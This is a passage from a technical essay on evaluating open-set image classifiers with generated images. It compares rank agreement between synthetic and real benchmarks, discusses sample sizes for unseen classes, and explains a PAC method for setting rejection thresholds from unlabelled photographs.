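On ImageNet, Mukhoti and colleagues tested four vision transformers on their generated images and on ImageNet-O, the set of real photographs that had fooled a ResNet-50. The unfamiliarity score in this table is the entropy of the classifier's probabilities:

| Model | AUROC, ImageNet-O | AUROC, generated images |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | 91.4% | 84.7% |
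| ViT-L/32 | 90.5% | 81.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | 89.2% | 80.6% |
| ViT-B/32 | 84.9% | 77.0% |

The generated images were harder than the real ones, but the four models ranked in the same order on both. This is weak evidence that generated results hold for real classes, because four models can be ranked in only 24 ways, so an unrelated test would match by chance one time in 24. A team can also often predict the ranking from accuracy on known classes, which takes no extra work to measure. A generated test is only worth the trouble if it predicts the ranking better than that accuracy does.

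The version that Mukhoti and colleagues published in 2023 has more data, with two convolutional networks, more scores and three more sets of real images. (It also has different ImageNet-O figures for some models.) The agreement between two orders can be measured with Spearman's rank correlation,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks and $n$ is the number of models. It is 1 for identical orders, −1 for opposite ones and about 0 on average for unrelated ones. With four models, swapping two neighbours gives 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. These are the correlations between the generated images and each real set for the four transformers, calculated from the published AUROCs:

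| Score | ImageNet-O | Species | OpenImage-O | Texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Energy | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

So the perfect match depended on the choice of score and real test set. But the real sets also produce different orders. With entropy, the correlation between ImageNet-O and OpenImage-O is only 0.4, so the generated images predicted the order on OpenImage-O just as well as ImageNet-O did.

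The published table contains better evidence for a different use, choosing a score for a given classifier. For each of the six networks, the scores tested (five for the transformers, six for the others) rank in the same order on the generated images as on all four real sets. This holds even though energy beat the largest logit on two networks and lost to it on the other four. However, most of these scores are calculated in closely related ways from the same logits, and the comparison doesn't include k-NN or relative Mahalanobis, whose ranks changed most between real benchmarks.

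### Images that show no object

The generated images contain patches of a known class in an odd order. A picture based on a dog might have fur, an ear and some grass, but no recognisable dog. As with Dream-OOD's pictures, nobody can say whether "dog" is a wrong answer. Whether an image counts as unfamiliar depends on the ensemble.

Mukhoti and colleagues checked their CIFAR-10 images with a second ensemble, whose labels mostly didn't match the original classes. But they built both ensembles from the same six network designs, and later tested detection on those designs too. The ImageNet test is less circular because its ensemble consisted of three small networks (ResNet-18, MobileNet-v3 and EfficientNet-B0) that were not among the models they tested.

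Their reply to the lack of realism is that an image doesn't have to show a real object if it has the right properties, which here means looking like the training images without belonging to a known class. They support this with a training experiment. They trained CIFAR-100 classifiers to give uniform probabilities on a set of extra images, then measured AUROC on Tiny ImageNet, a separate set of real photographs:

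| Extra training images | ResNet-50 | Wide ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5% | 81.8% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 82.8% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 83.1% | 83.0% |
| Generated images | 84.4% | 85.6% |

Training on the scrambled images helped more than training on real photographs of other classes, so the scrambled images must have something in common with real unseen classes, at least for these networks. But being useful for training doesn't show that they are good test images.

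### Order, size and absorption

A generated test could correctly predict the order of models, the size of the error, or which known class absorbs which unseen one. These can come apart, as in this invented example with two classifiers and pangolins:

| | Generated pangolins accepted | Real pangolins accepted | Most common label, generated | Most common label, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 15% | 40% | Spotted hyena | Warthog |
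| Classifier B | 30% | 55% | Spotted hyena | Warthog |

A team using the generated test to choose between the two would correctly pick A. But a team using it to predict errors would underestimate the error rate by 25 percentage points, and a team using it to correct animal counts would subtract pangolins from the wrong species.

Mukhoti's results give little reason to expect the size of the error on generated images to hold for real ones. With entropy as the score, the best transformer had an AUROC of 85% on the generated images, but 66% on Species, 92% on ImageNet-O, 94% on OpenImage-O and 97% on Texture. Some of this spread is due to faults in the real sets, such as the many known classes in Species. Even so, the real sets don't give a single figure for a generated test to match. The reserve would have to say which real classes, photographed by which cameras, it wants to predict the error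 for.

Their images can't be used to study absorption because they have no true class to put in the rows of an absorption table. Images generated from a class name can be used for this, and there is some reason to expect the results to hold for real images. If a classifier labels a real bushpig as a warthog because of its body shape, it should do the same with a generated bushpig of that shape. But generators tend to turn rare subjects into common ones. If the generator gives its bushpigs the long curved tusks of a warthog, the test will show absorption by "warthog" that may not happen with real bushpigs.

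The team can check whether results on generated classes hold for real ones by using unseen classes for which it has real photographs. Suppose it makes one absorption table from real photographs of eight classes and another from generated pictures of the same classes, and the most common label matches for six of the eight. This is encouraging if the six labels are varied, but means very little if the classifier labels almost everything unfamiliar as a hyena.

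### Evidence from larger comparisons

Studies of other tasks have compared generated and real tests more thoroughly. Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces*, ran 24 face-recognition models on 12 generated datasets and 7 real ones. The task was to decide whether two pictures show the same person. For each generated dataset, they averaged the rank correlation with the real datasets over four measures of error:

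| Generated dataset | Average rank correlation with real datasets |
|---|---|
| MorphFace | 0.87 |
| Vec2Face | 0.87 |
| DCFace | 0.77 |
| CemiFace | 0.65 |
| SynMulti-PIE | 0.03 |
| ControlFace10k | −0.52 |

With 24 models, a correlation of 0.87 is very unlikely to be due to chance. Results on the two best generated datasets matched results on the real datasets about as closely as results on the real datasets matched each other. But choosing models by their results on the worst generated dataset would have been worse than choosing at random, and the two worst datasets were the ones their creators had designed for evaluation.

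Generated datasets had to look like real photographs to predict the order well, but that was not enough. The datasets furthest from real images, by a standard measure of distance between image collections, all predicted the order poorly. However, CemiFace was closer to the real datasets than Vec2Face was and predicted the order less well. A generator for the reserve therefore can't be chosen just because its pictures look the most realistic.

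Agreement also depended on the kind of error. For Vec2Face, the rank correlation was 0.89 at the threshold where false matches and missed matches are equally common, but 0.77 at a threshold so strict that the system never matches two different people. The strict threshold depends on the most similar pairs of strangers, and Borsukiewicz and colleagues suggest that generated datasets have an unnatural set of such pairs. Rare, confident errors on unseen classes may be hard to predict from generated classes for the same reason.

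Generated drone images ranked models in the same order as real ones in one test but not in another. In *Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?*, Zhi, Du and colleagues (2026) first compared four models for finding debris on roads, using 76 real images and 200 generated from real drone footage. All four scored lower on the generated images, but their order stayed the same. The researchers then compared four detectors of vehicles and pedestrians on 1,610 real images and 446 generated ones. All four scored higher on the generated images, a different model came first, and three of the six pairwise comparisons reversed, as many as would reverse on average if the two orders were unrelated.

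The two cases differed in task, models and generator, so it is unclear why the second one failed. Its generated images contained too few small objects, which could favour a model that is good at large ones, but Zhi and colleagues do not claim that this caused the failure.

For the debris test, they also checked whether the differences between models were larger than chance would produce, by resampling the images 10,000 times and recalculating each difference. They count a preference as preserved only if the 95% ranges for the real and generated images lie on the same side of zero. If either range includes zero, they treat the comparison as unresolved. The reserve should use this rule too, because two similar classifiers can easily end up in the wrong order when tested on only a few real photographs.

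*Benchmarks for Vision-Language Models in Urban Perception Should Be Reliability-Aware and Negotiated* (2026) also found, in a smaller comparison, that models' descriptions of streets agreed less with people's on synthetic scenes than on photographs, but the ranking of the models was the same.

### Generated and internet images in ODE

*ODE* (Tu, Hu and Sang, 2024) generates images to test multimodal models for hallucination, meaning reports of objects or attributes that are not in the picture. The paper calls the test "open-set" in the sense that it uses new images and new combinations of familiar objects, such as a dog with an unusual companion.

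Tu and colleagues tested models on photographs from COCO, a popular older dataset, and on recent photographs from the internet and images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, all with similar content. The models did better on COCO than on the other two sets, where their results were close. Tu and colleagues suggest that the models had seen the COCO photographs in training. If so, new generated images can be a better guide to performance on new photographs than old photographs are.

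However, their results changed a great deal when they moved from one generated set to another. This table shows accuracy on questions about whether an object is present, for uncommon pairs of objects:

| Model | Images from FLUX | Images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 67% | 67% |
| InstructBLIP | 52% | 72% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 51% | 94% |
| CogVLM | 41% | 93% |
| mPLUG-Owl | 38% | 66% |

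MiniGPT-4 is first on one set and fourth on the other, and the rank correlation between the two sets is only 0.1. Because the updates Tu and colleagues make can change the objects as well as the generator, they attribute the differences to how well the models understand various concepts. Whatever the cause, close agreement between internet images and one generated set doesn't guarantee close agreement with the next.

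### Training and testing on the same kind of unknown

Some systems learn to reject unknown classes by training on examples of classes outside the known set. Testing these systems on the same kinds of examples will make the results look too good. *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect by dividing ImageNet classes into known classes, "negatives" that the system was trained to reject, and unknowns that appeared only in the test. The test also included new images of the negatives.

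They did this in three ways. In the first, the known classes were dogs, the negatives were other four-legged animals, and the unknowns were things like vehicles and food. In the second, the known classes and negatives were different dogs, and the unknowns were other four-legged animals. In the third, all three groups were similar to each other. This table shows AUROC with confidence as the score, for ordinary training and for training that teaches the network to give uniform probabilities on negatives:

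| Split | Negatives, ordinary training | Negatives, trained to reject | Unknowns, ordinary training | Unknowns, trained to reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 78% | 99% | 88% | 97% |
| Second | 70% | 92% | 77% | 82% |
| Third | 74% | 91% | 80% | 83% |

The special training raised AUROC by 18 to 22 points on the negatives but by only 3 to 9 on the unknowns. Before the training, the negatives were harder to detect than the unknowns in every split, and afterwards they were easier. A developer who tested only on negatives would badly overestimate the benefit on unknowns.

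Bisgin and colleagues prefer a measure that also counts correct labels. They set the threshold to accept 10% of the unseen images, then record the share of known images that the system accepts and labels correctly. In the third split, the special training raised that share from 43% to 66% when the unseen images were negatives, but only from 54% to 57% when they were unknowns.

Their negatives were real photographs. With generated negatives, the classifier can also learn traces the generator leaves in its images, so testing with the same generator may inflate the results even when the test classes are new. Suppose the reserve trains its classifier to reject generated cheetahs and donkeys, and it then accepts 4% of new cheetah images from the same generator, 20% of bushpig images from that generator and 45% of bushpig images from another. The last figure is the most relevant to real bushpigs,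 because neither the class nor the generator appeared in training.

Training on generated examples can still help. When Abbas and colleagues trained a classifier of online comments to reject generated film reviews, its FPR95 on real reviews was 10%, compared with 62% for the best of four scores that needed no such training. But they had prompted the language model for the kind of text they later tested on. Bisgin's results suggest that the benefit would be smaller for kinds of text that nobody had thought to generate.

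### How many classes to sample

A test with 12 unseen classes and 50 pictures of each has 600 pictures, but it is mainly a sample of 12.

If there are $m$ classes with $k$ pictures each, the standard error of the average acceptance rate is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{s^2}{m} + \frac{v}{mk}}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the true acceptance rates between classes, and $v$ is the average of $a(1-a)$ over the classes' acceptance rates $a$. Suppose the rates average 40% with a standard deviation of 30 points, which makes $v$ equal to 0.15:

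| Classes | Pictures per class | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 200 | 17 points |
| 12 | 50 | 9 points |
| 12 | 500 | 9 points |
| 60 | 10 | 4 points |

Using ten times as many pictures of the same 12 classes barely reduces the standard error. Treating the 600 pictures as independent would give a standard error of 2 points, which is far too small.

The same reasoning applies to how many classes fail. The reserve might say that a class fails if the system accepts more than 20% of its pictures. Suppose it tests 60 classes and none fails. If 5% of all classes failed, the chance of seeing no failures in 60 would be $0.95^{60}$, or about 4.6%. The team can therefore be about 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 5%. When no class fails, this limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of classes tested. With one failure in 60, the limit rises to about 8%. With no failures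 in 11, it is 24%.

These limits apply only to classes sampled in the same way. If the reserve picks 60 species at random from a list of East African mammals and birds, the result covers that list, but not vehicles or unlisted species. It also gives a rare shrew the same weight as a common antelope. If the team drops the species that its generator draws badly, the limit covers only the ones it draws well. The 11 classes the reserve picked by hand have no such limit because they aren't a random sample.

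A random sample of classes doesn't remove the difference between generated and real images either, so the team still needs the four-group comparison.

### A guarantee that uses real unlabelled images

Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018), in *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, show how to set a threshold that will reject a chosen share of inputs from unseen classes, such as 95%. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", meaning that the result holds with high probability and within a small margin. The method needs a collection of inputs from known classes, an unlabelled collection that also contains some inputs from unseen classes, and the share of the second collection that comes from unseen classes. It does not need labelled examples of those classes.

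Call that share $u$, and let $F(t)$ be the proportion of a group whose unfamiliarity score is at most $t$. The unlabelled collection is a mixture of known and unseen inputs, so

$$F_{\text{mix}}(t) = (1-u)\,F_{\text{known}}(t) + u\,F_{\text{unseen}}(t)$$

and therefore

$$F_{\text{unseen}}(t) = \frac{F_{\text{mix}}(t) - (1-u)\,F_{\text{known}}(t)}{u}$$

Suppose 10% of the reserve's unlabelled photographs show unseen classes. At some threshold, the system accepts 95% of known photographs and 86% of the unlabelled ones. Then $F_{\text{unseen}}$ is (0.86 − 0.9 × 0.95)/0.1 = 0.05, so the system accepts 5% of the unseen photographs and rejects the other 95%. The method picks the highest threshold that reaches the target, because this rejects the fewest known inputs.

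The estimate is sensitive to small errors. If the system had accepted 87% of the unlabelled photographs instead of 86%, the result would be 15% instead of 5%. Dividing by $u$ multiplies any error, so the method needs a lot of data when unseen inputs are rare. To miss at most a share $q + \epsilon$ of unseen inputs with probability at least $1-\delta$, each collection must contain more than

$$n = \frac{1}{2}\ln\!\left(\frac{2}{1-\sqrt{1-\delta}}\right)\frac{1}{\epsilon^2}\left(\frac{2-u}{u}\right)^2$$

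inputs, where $q$ is the share of misses the method aims for and $\epsilon$ is the extra margin. With $q$, $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ all at 5%, the system will reject at least 90% of unseen inputs, with a 95% chance that this holds. The required sizes are:

| Unseen share of the unlabelled inputs | Inputs needed in each collection |
|---|---|
| 50% | 7,900 |
| 20% | 71,000 |
| 10% | 315,000 |
| 1% | 35 million |

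In practice, fewer inputs may be enough. In a simulation by Liu and colleagues with a target of 98%, the system rejected 97.5% of unseen inputs on average when each collection had 10,000 inputs and the unseen share was 10%. With only 100 inputs and an unseen share of 1%, it rejected 71%.

The guarantee holds however bad the unfamiliarity score is, but a bad score causes more false alarms. If the score couldn't distinguish known from unseen inputs at all, rejecting 95% of the unseen ones would mean rejecting about 95% of the known ones too. On six standard datasets, the share of known inputs rejected ranged from 4% to 27%, and it was higher on images.

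Users rarely know $u$ exactly. An overestimate keeps the guarantee valid as long as unseen inputs tend to get higher scores than known ones, but it lowers the threshold. In the experiments, overestimating $u$ by at most 1 percentage point increased false alarms by 1 to 34 points. The inputs must also be independent draws, and 20 photographs of one warthog taken in a burst are not independent.

The guarantee's most important assumption is that future unseen inputs come from the same distribution as those in the unlabelled collection. Their overall share can change, as long as the mix of classes among them stays the same. Liu and colleagues note that the guarantee therefore doesn't cover adversaries, such as a poacher who learns what the system misses. It also doesn't cover a species that arrives after the team collected the photographs. Because the guarantee is an average over all unseen inputs,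 the system could accept every pangolin and still reach its target if pangolins made up only 1% of those inputs.

Generated images can't replace the unlabelled photographs. If the reserve mixed generated pangolins into its known photographs and ran the method on those, the guarantee would apply to generated pangolins rather than real ones. The reserve could instead set its threshold with real unlabelled photographs, then run generated pangolins through the system to look for a class whose errors the average would hide.
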